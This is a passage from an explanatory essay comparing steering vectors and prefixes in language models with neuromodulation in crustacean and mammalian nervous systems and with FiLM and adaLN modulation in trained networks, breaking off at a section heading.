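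The proof relies on having so many random units that some will happen to have almost the same weights as the units of a trained network that computes the desired function. Training then only has to silence the others, which it can do by giving them strongly negative biases. Williams and colleagues proved a similar result over a limited time span for recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves.

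The proof requires enormous widths, but in practice far fewer units can be enough. Williams and colleagues gave one network of 32,000 hidden units a separate set of biases for each of seven image-recognition tasks, such as reading handwritten digits. It did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks, and significantly worse on only one. Each task required 32,000 trained biases, compared with about 25 million trained parameters in the fully trained network.

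A steering vector also shifts thresholds, as the first section showed, but it can't shift each one independently. Suppose three units in the next layer have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A steering vector (a, b) shifts their input sums by a, b and a + b. Separate biases could silence the third unit alone, but a steering vector can't, because leaving the first two sums unchanged requires a = b = 0, which leaves the third unchanged too.

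In GPT-2 XL, each MLP block has 6,400 units, but a steering vector has only 1,600 entries, so it can shift at most 1,600 of those units independently, and these shifts determine the rest. The same vector also determines the shifts in every later layer, and changing the steering strength only scales the whole pattern. Training a bias for every unit would set 307,200 values independently across the model's 48 blocks.

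Normalisation also limits how strongly the activation can affect any one unit, because it rescales the activation to a limited length. A learned bias, by contrast, can be as negative as necessary. To silence a unit reliably, a steering vector may have to make up so much of the activation that little of the input remains.

We can therefore infer little from the result by Williams and colleagues about what a single steering vector can do. But a trained language model already has many useful skills, and eliciting one should take far fewer degrees of freedom than building it from random weights.

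### What a prefix can't add

Research on prefix-tuning helps clarify the difference between bringing out a skill and adding one. In prefix-tuning, developers train a few extra vectors and place them before the user's text at every layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) showed that such a prefix can't change how an attention head divides its attention within the text.

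Suppose a head gives three words attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. For a prefix of one vector, the head's output becomes

new output = p·c + (1 − p)·old output

where p is the attention given to the prefix and c is a vector that doesn't depend on the text. This is much like steering with c at a strength that varies with the input, while shrinking the rest of the output.

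Petrov and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer trained to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. On descending order, it scored 85% after full fine-tuning but 0% with prefix-tuning. The original model attends to the smallest digits first, and a prefix can't make it attend to the largest first.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another model to sort digits in ascending order, sort them in descending order, add 1 to each digit, or add 2 to each digit, without telling it which of the four tasks to perform. A prefix could select any of them with 90 to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model with the same training, a prefix could also combine two skills, sorting the digits in ascending order and then adding 1, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% accuracy on a new task, counting how often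 each digit occurs.

Steering has a little more freedom than a prefix within one attention layer, because it changes the text's own activations. A head scores how relevant position j is to position i with x_iᵀHx_j, where x_i and x_j are the activations and H comes from the weights. Ignoring normalisation and word order, adding v to both gives

(x_i + v)ᵀH(x_j + v) = x_iᵀHx_j + x_iᵀHv + vᵀHx_j + vᵀHv

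The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so they don't affect how position i divides its attention. The third term makes some words more relevant, but by the same amount for every i. A steering vector could therefore make every position attend more to names, but it couldn't make verbs attend to names and nouns attend to dates unless the head already tended to, because that would require changing H. Petrov and colleagues derive similar terms for the effect of a prefix on the next attention layer.

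Other theoretical results seem to contradict these limits. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reports that a suitable transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function, given the right prefix. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a similar result for a single attention layer with random weights, using a soft prompt, a prefix that enters only at the model's input.

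In Hsu and Lai's construction, the prompt acts as a lookup table, and each of its vectors stores an example input of the function with its answer. Attention averages the stored answers, giving most weight to the examples closest to the new input. The new input is a single token, so there is no attention within the text to rearrange, and the limit found by Petrov and colleagues doesn't restrict the construction.

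The prompt has to be long. For the smoothest functions that Hsu and Lai consider, the error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2 + d)) with n prompt vectors, where d is the number of dimensions in which the input varies. Halving the error takes 4 times as many vectors for d = 2 and 64 times as many for d = 10. The vectors also have to get longer as n grows. Someone who adds one fixed vector can't reduce the error this way.

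*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes experiments on a network trained to predict tosses of coins with many different biases. Soft prompts improved its predictions on new tasks, but couldn't make it predict optimally when every coin had one of only two biases. Changing the weights allowed more flexibility. Steering, like a prefix, seems best suited to selecting among things a model can already do.

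### Properties that don't lie on a straight line

A fixed vector also works only if the desired change has the same direction for every input, which is not true of properties arranged in a curve. Some transformers, for example, represent the days of the week in a circle. If we space the days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), moving from Monday to Tuesday requires adding about (−0.38, 0.78). Moving from Thursday to Friday requires adding about (0, −0.87), which is almost the opposite direction.

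The seven steps from one day to the next add up to zero, so the difference of means for "one day later" is the zero vector. Collecting more examples wouldn't help. A rotation would work for every day if it turned each activation by 51.4°, as in the version by Dang and Ngo. Setting every activation to the same angle would map every day to the same day.

Dalili and colleagues allow for more general curves. They treat activations as points on a sphere and compute a new direction for each input, towards nearby examples of the desired behaviour and away from nearby examples of the undesired one. If an input is too far from all the examples, their method weakens the steering or turns it off. They report better results than earlier steering methods in nearly all their tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity on four models. However, the signal is more complicated, because the method has to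 look up stored examples while the model runs instead of adding one vector.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Even where a straight line works, it may not be the only one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector's effect can't reveal which direction the model itself uses. For small changes, one can approximate the effect on the model's output scores as Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each entry of the activation. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

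J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

For example, if the output depended only on the first two entries of an activation, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) would produce the same output. The argument is sound but limited, because J differs between inputs, and a direction that has no effect on the output for one input may have an effect for another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea with five traits, such as politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector hardly changed the traits, as measured by automatic classifiers. The difference averaged 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

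The added vectors had little effect on the trait the classifiers measured, but they did change the model's output scores. A vector as long as the steering vector changed the next-token scores 54 to 84% as much as steering did in Llama, and 85 to 105% as much in Qwen.

The paper also estimates that 86 to 94% of the activation space has no effect on behaviour, based on the number of dimensions in which activations varied across 200 prompts. But 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 of the 4,096 dimensions in the Llama model. Pushing the activation along a direction in which it didn't vary across those prompts could still have a large effect.

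In another test, vectors computed by difference of means and by principal component analysis had similar effects on the traits despite pointing in very different directions. The two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54). This may mean that many different vectors produce the same sentiment, or that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's: quite different vectors can produce similar amounts of a trait while changing other parts of the output. This agrees with earlier results from SteerCheck and the seven kinds of training prompt. It matters most to anyone using steering to find out how a model represents honesty or fear.

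### How long an injected signal lasts

A transformer builds a new residual stream for each token from that token's own vector, so nothing carries over directly from the previous position. An earlier injection can still affect a new token through the stored keys and values and through the text the model has already written.

Keys and values are vectors that each attention layer computes from the activation at every position. To process a later position, the layer compares it with the keys to weight each earlier position, then combines the values according to those weights. If someone adds a steering vector at one position after layer 10, it affects the keys and values at that position in later layers but not in the first ten.

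In the formula for prefix-tuning, a stored value's influence on a later position is proportional to the attention p it receives. If a model wrote 100 tokens with steering and 900 without, and a head attended equally to all of them, the steered tokens would receive 10% of the attention. After another 9,000 tokens without steering, they would receive 1%.

Real heads don't spread their attention equally, so the influence needn't fade this smoothly. A head that attends to one particular word can still read that word's stored value thousands of tokens later, along with the traces of steering in it. Time alone doesn't weaken the traces either, so they are just as strong after a conversation stops for a week, provided the stored values remain. These conclusions come from how attention works, not from measurements of how long steering effects last in practice. However, in the UK AISI experiment,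 models could sometimes identify a vector after it had been switched off, which shows that the stored traces can influence a later answer.

The second route is the text the model has written. A steered model that has written three angry paragraphs will probably continue in an angry tone, because it takes them as input like any other text. Removing the stored traces, as UK AISI did in part of its experiment, would leave those paragraphs in place.

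A recurrent network can hold on to a signal more directly, because part of its activity carries over from each step to the next. If 90% carries over, a single push of size 1 is still 0.35 after ten steps without new input. A standard transformer has no built-in decay of this kind. To give one a mood that rises quickly and fades slowly, a developer has to control the signal's strength from outside, for example by multiplying it by 0.9 after each token.

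## How do neuromodulators change what a nervous system does?

Neuromodulators work mostly by altering the ion channels and synapses through which other signals act on neurons. The same wiring can therefore produce different behaviour when different neuromodulators are present. A neuromodulator's effect depends on which receptors each cell carries and on what the circuit is already doing, so it's hard to assign any neuromodulator a single job such as signalling reward or regulating mood.

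### From release to effect

In ordinary fast transmission, an electrical pulse called a spike reaches the end of a neuron and makes it release a chemical into a narrow gap, the synapse. The chemical binds to receptors on the next neuron that are themselves ion channels. These open within about a millisecond and let charged atoms through, which makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The signal goes from one cell to another and is usually over within milliseconds.

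*Neuromodulation and Individuality* (Maloney, 2021) lists volume release (into the fluid around many cells), broad connections and slower, longer action as typical features of neuromodulators. Some neuromodulators come from neurons with widely branching fibres, such as those of the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that sends noradrenaline throughout the central nervous system. Others spread by diffusion or travel in the blood. Diffusion is quick only over short distances, because going ten times as far takes about a hundred times as long.

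Most receptors for neuromodulators are G protein-coupled receptors, which contain no ion channel. Their effect takes several steps:

1. The neuromodulator binds to the outside of the receptor, which changes shape.
2. The receptor activates G proteins on the inner side of the cell membrane.
3. The G proteins speed up or slow down an enzyme that makes a second messenger, a small molecule that carries the signal through the cell. A common one is cyclic AMP (cAMP).
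4. The second messenger changes the activity of other enzymes, which modify ion channels and the machinery that releases transmitters.
5. The neuron now responds differently to its ordinary inputs.

Some G proteins act on channels directly, which is faster. The change lasts until the cell reverses it, which can take minutes. If the neuromodulator also changes how synapses strengthen or weaken, the effects can last for days after the chemical is gone.

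In *Does Differential Receptor Distribution Underlie Variable Responses to a Neuropeptide in the Lobster Cardiac System?* (2021), Muscato, Walsh and colleagues tested the first few steps. They put the gene for a lobster receptor into insect cells, then raised the cells' cAMP with a drug. A lobster neuropeptide (a short chain of amino acids that neurons release) reduced this rise in cells with the receptor but had no effect on cells without it.

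The line between fast and slow signals isn't sharp. Serotonin receptors fall into seven families, and according to *Neuromodulator regulation and emotions* (2024), those in the 5-HT3 family are ion channels. Serotonin can therefore also act quickly on cells that have 5-HT3 receptors.

### How feedback limits release

Several processes limit the amount of a neuromodulator. Transporter proteins take dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin back into cells, and enzymes break down neuropeptides. Many neurons also have receptors for the chemical they release, called autoreceptors. As the chemical builds up around a neuron, its autoreceptors reduce further release.

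A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Let C be the concentration, R the release rate without feedback, f the strength of the feedback and k the rate of clearance:

change in C per second = R − fC − kC

The concentration settles at R / (k + f). With R = 10 and k = 1, that is 10 without feedback and 2 with f = 4. If a drug halves clearance, so that k = 0.5, the concentration doubles to 20 without feedback but rises only from 2 to about 2.2 with it. Feedback also makes the concentration settle five times faster with k = 1 and f = 4, because settling time is proportional to 1 / (k + f).

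The protection weakens if the autoreceptors become less sensitive. If f falls to 1 while k stays at 0.5, the concentration rises to 6.7. This loss of sensitivity is one proposed reason why antidepressants that block serotonin uptake take weeks to work.

Neuromodulators also regulate one another. *Neuromodulator regulation and emotions* describes a serotonin receptor that reduces transmitter release in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. Another serotonin receptor inhibits dopamine release there. Maloney adds that experiments on one neuromodulator can alter the strength of others over long periods. An experimenter who changes serotonin may therefore measure an effect of dopamine.

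### One circuit, several rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters is one of the best places to see how neuromodulators affect a whole circuit. It has only about 30 neurons, which control the stomach muscles. Researchers know how these neurons connect, can recognise the same ones in every animal, and can keep the ganglion working in a dish.

Neurons in the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters produce a slow rhythm that moves the teeth inside the stomach and a faster one, the pyloric rhythm, that helps to filter food. Neuromodulators can start, stop or reshape these rhythms, and some neurons can switch from one to the other. In 1990, Patsy Dickinson and co-workers reported that a single neuropeptide could fuse two separate stomach rhythms in a lobster into one.

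The pyloric rhythm runs at about one cycle per second. A group of pacemaker neurons fires a burst that inhibits the other neurons. When the inhibition ends, the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron rebounds with a burst, followed by the pyloric constrictor neurons. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (Schneider, Cronin and colleagues, 2024) lists the neurons that respond to three neuropeptides: proctolin, crustacean cardioactive peptide (CCAP) and red pigment concentrating hormone (RPCH).

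| Neuron | Number in each crab | Proctolin | CCAP | RPCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior burster (pacemaker) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pyloric dilator (pacemaker) | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Lateral pyloric (LP) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pyloric constrictor | 3–5 | Most | No | No |

All three peptides activate the same current, a flow of positive charge into the cell that makes the neuron easier to excite, but they produce different rhythms. CCAP greatly increases the firing of the LP neuron, while proctolin produces a rhythm much like the one in the intact nervous system. The rhythms differ partly because proctolin excites neurons that CCAP doesn't act on directly. The peptides also strengthen different synapses, so the table explains only part of the difference.

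In a living crab, the circuit is always exposed to neuromodulators. Neurons in nearby ganglia release a mixture of them through a single nerve, and others arrive in the blood. When experimenters cut the nerve, the pyloric rhythm slows greatly or stops, even though the wiring within the ganglion is intact.

### Why the same chemical has different effects

Receptors may account for some of the differences between animals as well as between cells. Muscato and colleagues studied a neuropeptide that usually makes the lobster heart beat more slowly and weakly but strengthens its beat in some animals. They recorded each heart's response, then measured the activity of four candidate receptor genes in the nine neurons that drive the heart. Animals with more activity in one of these genes tended to have a smaller increase, or a larger decrease, in the strength of the beat (correlation −0.5). The other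 three genes showed no significant relationship. This correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained and doesn't show that the receptor caused the difference.

A neuromodulator's effect also depends on the circuit's current state. Muscato and colleagues cite work showing that two neurons that excite the stomach circuits have less effect when a circuit is already very active. They also cite evidence that a neuropeptide makes slow rhythms slower but barely changes fast ones.

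We can see how this happens in a single neuron with the measurements in Schneider, Itani and colleagues (2022), *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output*. They injected current into the LP neuron and described its firing rate with the curve

firing rate = a(I − I₀)^b

where I is the current in nanoamps, I₀ is the current at which firing starts, a sets the height of the curve and b its shape. Proctolin raised the average a from 10.3 to 14.9 and lowered the average b from 0.29 to 0.17. With these averages, a current 1 nanoamp above the starting point gives 10.3 spikes per second without proctolin and 14.9 with it, a rise of about 45%. At 4 nanoamps, the rates are 15.4 and 18.8, a rise of only 22%. The neuron is closer to its maximum rate, so the same dose has less room to act.

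### Making individuals more alike

Neuromodulators can also affect how much animals differ from one another. The same ion channel can be several times more abundant in one crab's LP neuron than in another's, yet these neurons behave quite similarly in the working circuit. The 2022 study examined whether neuropeptides help produce this similarity.

Each crab has only one LP neuron, so it is easy to compare between animals. The researchers cut the nerve that supplies neuromodulators and blocked the neuron's synapses. In 16 experiments, they tested the neuron without peptides, with 1 micromolar (µM) proctolin, and with 0.5 µM each of proctolin and CCAP. They injected steps of current from 0 to 5 nanoamps, and inhibited the neuron for 10 seconds at a time to measure its rebound. They measured variation between animals with the standard deviation of each measure or, where possible, the coefficient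 of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

Variation between animals was lower with the peptides on every measure, and it rose again on nearly every measure after the researchers washed the peptides out. Adding CCAP to proctolin did not consistently reduce variation further, probably because the dose of proctolin was already high enough to activate almost all the available current.

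Some of the reduction occurs because the CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. With proctolin, the average number of rebound spikes rose from about 284 to 659. The standard deviation rose proportionally less, so the CV fell even though the animals had become less alike in absolute terms. For other measures, such as the delay before the first rebound spike, the standard deviation itself fell, which is better evidence that the neurons had become more similar.

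The study has two other weaknesses. Each condition has only one value for the variation between animals, and the researchers didn't test whether the differences between these values could be due to chance. In four experiments, the neuron didn't fire without peptides, so they substituted results from other animals. Leaving out the silent neurons may well have made the unmodulated group look less varied than it was.

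The peptides didn't seem to work by evening out the neurons' ion currents. In 11 further experiments, the currents that proctolin affects varied about as much between animals as the currents it doesn't affect. Computer models of the LP neuron suggested two other explanations, that extra excitation raises firing more in sluggish neurons than in active ones, and that it brings all of them closer to a similar maximum rate.

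The 2024 study examined the whole pyloric circuit rather than a single neuron, and used up to three peptides at once. It kept the total concentration constant, so in a mixture of three, each peptide made up a third of it.

| Total concentration | Peptides applied | Variation between animals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanomolar (nM) | One, two or three | No consistent change with more peptides |
| 30 nM | One, two or three | Mostly fell with each added peptide |
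| 1 µM | One or two | Lower than without peptides, but no consistent further fall with the second |

Cutting the nerve roughly doubled the CV of the rhythm's frequency in a group of 15 crabs. At 30 nM, each added peptide brought the CV closer to its original value. The timing of each neuron's burst within the cycle also became more alike between animals. Only the number and rate of spikes in the pyloric dilator neurons didn't consistently become less variable. A second group of 25 crabs, tested only at 30 nM, gave much the same results.

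The researchers think this effect arises from interactions within the circuit. Averaging could also make a mixture of peptides act more evenly than any one of them, if each crab randomly has more of some receptors and fewer of others. But averaging should then also reduce variation in the isolated LP neuron, which has receptors for all three peptides, and adding peptides didn't consistently do so.

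It is less certain that the number of peptides is what matters. The single peptide was always proctolin, the second was always CCAP and the third RPCH, so the number of peptides changed together with their identity. Keeping the total concentration constant also doesn't keep excitation constant. Suppose a receptor's response is c / (c + 1) at concentration c. One peptide at a concentration of 1 gives 0.5, while two at 0.5 each give 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.67 in a neuron with both receptors. A neuron with only the proctolin receptor would drop from 0.5 to 0.33. This might be why the pyloric dilator neurons, which respond only to proctolin, didn't follow the general pattern. The paper acknowledges that total activation wasn't constant.

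A neuromodulator can make individuals more alike in one behavior and less alike in another. Maloney describes experiments in which lowering serotonin made fruit flies differ more in their attraction to light but less in their preferences for smells. In another experiment, a drug that mimics serotonin still affected the variation between flies five days after it had washed out, which suggests a lasting change in their circuits.

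### Noradrenaline as gain

Many researchers have tried to describe a neuromodulator's effect on the whole brain with one number. In an influential 2005 theory, Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen proposed that noradrenaline adjusts the gain of neurons. For example, a neuron's response to an input x might be 1 / (1 + exp(−gx)), where g is the gain. Raising g from 0.5 to 1.5 then raises the response to x = 1 from 0.62 to 0.82 and lowers the response to x = −1 from 0.38 to 0.18, which makes strong and weak inputs easier to tell apart.

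Aston-Jones and Cohen distinguish two patterns of norepinephrine release. Short bursts after an important event raise gain in time to help the animal act on it. A steady high level raises gain more indiscriminately, which makes the animal more distractible but also more likely to explore other options. Recordings from monkeys support part of this, since neurons in the locus coeruleus respond to the signals an animal is watching for and little or not at all to irrelevant ones.

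Wainstein, Whyte and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence from pupillometry, fMRI, and RNN modelling...*, applied the idea to sudden changes in what people perceive. They showed 35 people drawings that changed in small steps from one object into another, such as a shark into a plane. At every picture, participants pressed a button to report which object they saw. Their pupils, which tend to widen when the locus coeruleus is active, started to widen about three pictures before the reported switch and were widest at the switch. People also tended to switch earlier on trials with wider pupils.

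The researchers then trained 50 simulated networks on a similar task and let the gain change with the network's uncertainty:

τ · dg/dt = 1 − g + γH

Here H measures uncertainty about which object is present, γ sets how strongly uncertainty raises the gain, and τ sets how quickly the gain changes. When two objects are equally likely, H is 0.69, so with γ = 0.6 the gain moves towards 1.41. When one object has a probability of 99%, H is 0.06 and the gain moves back towards 1.03.

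Networks with a larger γ switched earlier. Higher gain made the old interpretation unstable, mainly by strengthening the inhibition of the units that represented it. When the researchers disabled the inhibitory units responsible, the networks switched much later. The rise in gain around the switch resembles the pupil data, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers had built it into the equation.

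The model also predicted that large changes in activity should become less unusual around a switch. How unusual a change is can be expressed as an "energy", ln(1/p), where p is the probability of a change of that size. A change with a probability of 10% has an energy of 2.3, and one with a probability of 20% has an energy of 1.6. In brain scans from an earlier experiment with similar pictures, this energy was lowest at the switch. But these scans don't measure noradrenaline, and other causes of a rapid change in brain activity could give the same result.

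A more specific problem with the pupil evidence is that pupils widen after almost any event that matters for a task. In *The pupil response to perceptual switches*, Zhang, Marshev and Brascamp (2025) showed people a rotating sphere made of small triangles, whose ambiguous direction of rotation seems to reverse from time to time. Participants reported these reversals in one condition, and in the other they ignored the reversals and reported when the triangles flipped. In both conditions, the researchers detected reversals from eye movements, which tend to follow the perceived motion.

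Pupils widened after reversals that people had to report, but mainly narrowed after reversals they could ignore. Brascamp, de Hollander and colleagues had found a similar narrowing when each eye saw a different image (*Separable pupillary signatures of perception and action during perceptual multistability*, 2021). So most of the widening in earlier studies probably came from the reversal's importance to the task and not from whatever caused the reversal.

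Pupils still widened slightly around the time of ignored reversals, but the effect was significant only in people who had just spent time reporting them. The eye-movement method also marked more reversals than most people reported, which would make the results less clear. Wainstein and colleagues limit their claim to switches that matter for the task, and in their experiment the picture itself changed, so both sets of results can be right. Still, wide pupils at a reported switch aren't good evidence that noradrenaline caused the switch.

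### Neuromodulators as settings for learning

In 2002, Kenji Doya proposed that four neuromodulators correspond to quantities in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from rewards. After each step, a learner compares what happened with what it expected:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

V is the reward expected from a situation, r is the reward just received, and δ is the prediction error. The discount factor γ (unrelated to the γ in the gain equation) reduces the value of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets how much each error changes the expectation. For a choice between two actions with values Q₁ and Q₂, the probability of taking the first is

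1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

Doya assigned the quantities as follows:

| Neuromodulator | Quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error, δ | An unexpected reward of 1 gives δ = 1 |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | A reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.3 now if γ = 0.9, but 1.25 if γ = 0.5 |
| Noradrenaline | Consistency of choice, β | If Q₁ is 1 higher than Q₂, the first action has a 73% chance if β = 1, and 95% if β = 3 |
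| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | An error of 1 changes the expectation by 0.1 if α = 0.1, and by 0.5 if α = 0.5 |

The evidence is strongest for dopamine. In recordings from monkeys, many dopamine neurons fire more after an unexpected reward, hardly respond to a fully expected one, and fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive. These changes match those of δ. Some experiments have found that people with lowered serotonin levels more often choose a small reward now over a larger one later. Maloney cites evidence that neuromodulators influence learning in species from sea slugs to humans.

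The scheme's weakness is that it assigns each chemical a single function. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* (2024) reports that serotonin in the striatum rises before an expected reward, and rises more for rewards the animal values more. A discount factor should affect how much delayed rewards are worth, but there's no obvious reason for it to increase with the size of the reward.

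Noradrenaline's effect on choice is also hard to model. The formula for choice has the same form as the one for gain, so more noradrenaline should make choices more consistent. But Aston-Jones and Cohen associate a high steady level with more exploration. The timing of release seems to matter as much as the amount, and a single value of β doesn't capture timing.

### Dopamine and serotonin as partial opponents

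Another account pairs dopamine with reward and action, and serotonin with punishment and restraint. *Neuromodulator regulation and emotions* says that dopamine promotes reward-seeking while serotonin generally inhibits it, possibly through the serotonin receptor that inhibits dopamine release. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (2025) combined placebo-controlled drug experiments on healthy people and also found that the two chemicals have different roles in reward and punishment.

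Serotonin and dopamine have different roles, but they seem to be only partial opponents. Serotonin rises before a valued reward, which is hard to explain if it simply opposes reward. The two can also act together to increase dopamine release in the dorsal striatum.

Much of the difficulty probably comes from treating serotonin as one signal. In *The Serotonin 1B Receptor Modulates Striatal Activity Differentially Based on Behavioral Context*, Ng, Sharma and Nautiyal (2026) note that one part of the striatum contains nearly all of the 14 types of serotonin receptor. They recorded neurons there in mice that lacked only the 1B type, during tasks that involved acting, waiting and receiving rewards. Even losing this one type affected the neurons' activity differently depending on what the mouse was doing.

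## Can a network be built to use modulatory signals?

Networks that receive a modulatory signal throughout training can learn to use it well. Diffusion transformers, which generate images, do this on a large scale by rescaling and shifting the activations in every layer. Small networks inspired by neuromodulation can switch between behaviours when a single number changes. But none of the networks in this section is a language model, and most of those inspired by neuroscience have 200 units or fewer.

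### Scaling and shifting features

A steering vector acts on a network that never encountered it in training. If a signal is present during training, the weights that receive it can adapt to it. The standard way to do this is feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, write as

h′ = γ(z)h + β(z)

Here h is the activation of one feature and z is the control input. A second network, trained together with the first, uses z to compute a γ and a β for each feature. Ordinary steering is the special case in which, for every input, γ is 1 and β is the matching entry of αv.

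Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 for one input and −1 for another, and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the outputs are 2 and 0. Setting γ to 0 switches the feature off, and setting it to −1 gives 0 and 1, so only the second input gives a nonzero output. Changing β alone can't produce this reversal, because adding the same number to both activations leaves the first one higher.

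Perez and colleagues tested FiLM on CLEVR, a set of 700,000 questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. One network read the question and set γ and β for another network that processed the picture. The picture network had four blocks with 128 feature maps each, so the question could affect it only through 4 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 numbers. Each feature map is a 14 × 14 grid, and the same γ and β apply at every point on it, so the signal contains about a hundredth as many numbers as the activity it controls.

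The system answered 97.7% of questions correctly, compared with 95.5% for the best earlier method that used no extra training information and 92.6% for humans. The researchers then retrained it with parts of the signal removed or restricted and measured its accuracy on a validation set.

| Version trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full signal | 97.4% |
| Scaling only (β = 0) | 96.9% |
| Shifting only (γ = 1) | 95.9% |
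| γ limited to between 0 and 1 | 95.9% |
| Signal in the first block only | 97.3% |
| No signal | 21.4% |

They also took the fully trained system and replaced each γ with its average over the training set, so that scaling no longer depended on the question. Accuracy fell by 65.4 percentage points, compared with only 1.0 point when they did the same to β. The network relied on scaling when it had both, but a version trained with shifting alone lost only 1.5 points, so shifting can also be an effective form of control if the network learns to use it. Steering vectors may therefore be limited less by being additive than by the fact that networks aren't trained to receive them.

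Learned signals also allow some of the arithmetic used in steering. Perez and colleagues tested a system whose training pictures contained no cyan cubes. They took the γ and β values for a question about cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. The system could then count cyan cubes correctly. The arithmetic worked for only a third of the questions about new combinations, but on those it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 80.7%.

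### Adaptive normalisation in image generators

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. The network needs to know how far the process has gone and what the image should show. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, used a transformer for this task, with patches of the image as its tokens. Their method, adaptive layer normalisation (adaLN), applies the FiLM formula just after normalisation. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) gives it as

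h′ = (1 + γ) · LayerNorm(h) + β

LayerNorm subtracts the average of an activation's entries and then rescales them. In an ordinary transformer, the scale and shift that follow are fixed after training. With adaLN, a small network computes them from the current step and the image's label, giving every patch the same values. Since the shift, β, is added after the rescaling, normalisation doesn't cap its effect on the next operation the way it caps a steering vector's.

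In the best version, adaLN-Zero, another set of factors multiplies each block's output before it is added to the residual stream. These factors start at zero, so the blocks initially add nothing, and their effect develops gradually during training. The largest model has 28 blocks and represents each token with 1,152 numbers. With six modulation vectors per block, the signal has about 194,000 numbers, all computed from only the step and the label.

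Peebles and Xie compared adaLN-Zero with two other ways to supply the step and the label. One added them to the input as two extra tokens, and the other gave each block an extra attention layer to read them. adaLN-Zero produced better images than either throughout training. After 400,000 training steps, its image error on a standard measure was nearly half that of the version with extra tokens. It also needed the least computation, 118.6 billion operations per pass compared with 137.6 billion for the version with extra attention layers.

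Prompting usually beats steering in language models, but here modulation beat extra tokens, the closest equivalent to a prompt. One likely reason is that the network was trained with the modulation. Another is that modulation seems best suited to information that applies everywhere, and the step and the label matter to the whole image. A description such as "a red cube to the left of a blue ball" means different things for different patches. According to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), later models that generate images from text, such as PixArt-α, also use attention to bring in the description.

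Even a signal learned in training may need strengthening. Peebles and Xie also used classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the model with and without the label and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without label + s · (prediction with label − prediction without label)

If one entry of the prediction is 2 without the label and 3 with it, the result is 3 when s = 1 and 6 when s = 4. This resembles steering with a difference vector, except that it acts on the model's output and computes a new difference at every step.

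By 2025, diffusion transformers had replaced the U-Net design in advanced diffusion models. Researchers have also applied adaLN outside image generation. *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025) uses it to generate the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, and *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) uses it in a model that chooses actions based on a target total reward.

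### Two functions from one set of weights

FiLM and adaLN set separate values for each feature. A much simpler signal multiplies every weight by the same factor. James Finnis studied this case in his PhD research and describes the resulting network in *UESMANN*. With m for the level of the modulator, each unit computes

y = σ(b + (1 + m)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The weights have their normal strength at m = 0 and double strength at m = 1. Training alternates between the two levels, with a different target function for each.

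A single unit can show the effect. Suppose it has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a weight of 10 on each input, and a bias b of −15.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Output at m = 0 | Output at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At m = 0, the unit responds only if both inputs are on, while at m = 1 either input is enough. Raising the gain couldn't do this, because it would scale the bias along with the weights.

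Finnis reports that a network with two hidden units can learn any pair of Boolean functions, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. An ordinary network needs two hidden units to be able to learn any one of them, so the second function requires no extra units. Larger versions learned to switch from detecting vertical lines to horizontal ones, and to label handwritten digits in two ways. In another experiment, Finnis linked m to a robot's battery charge, so the robot shifted from exploring to heading for a power source as its battery ran down.

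### One factor in a recurrent network

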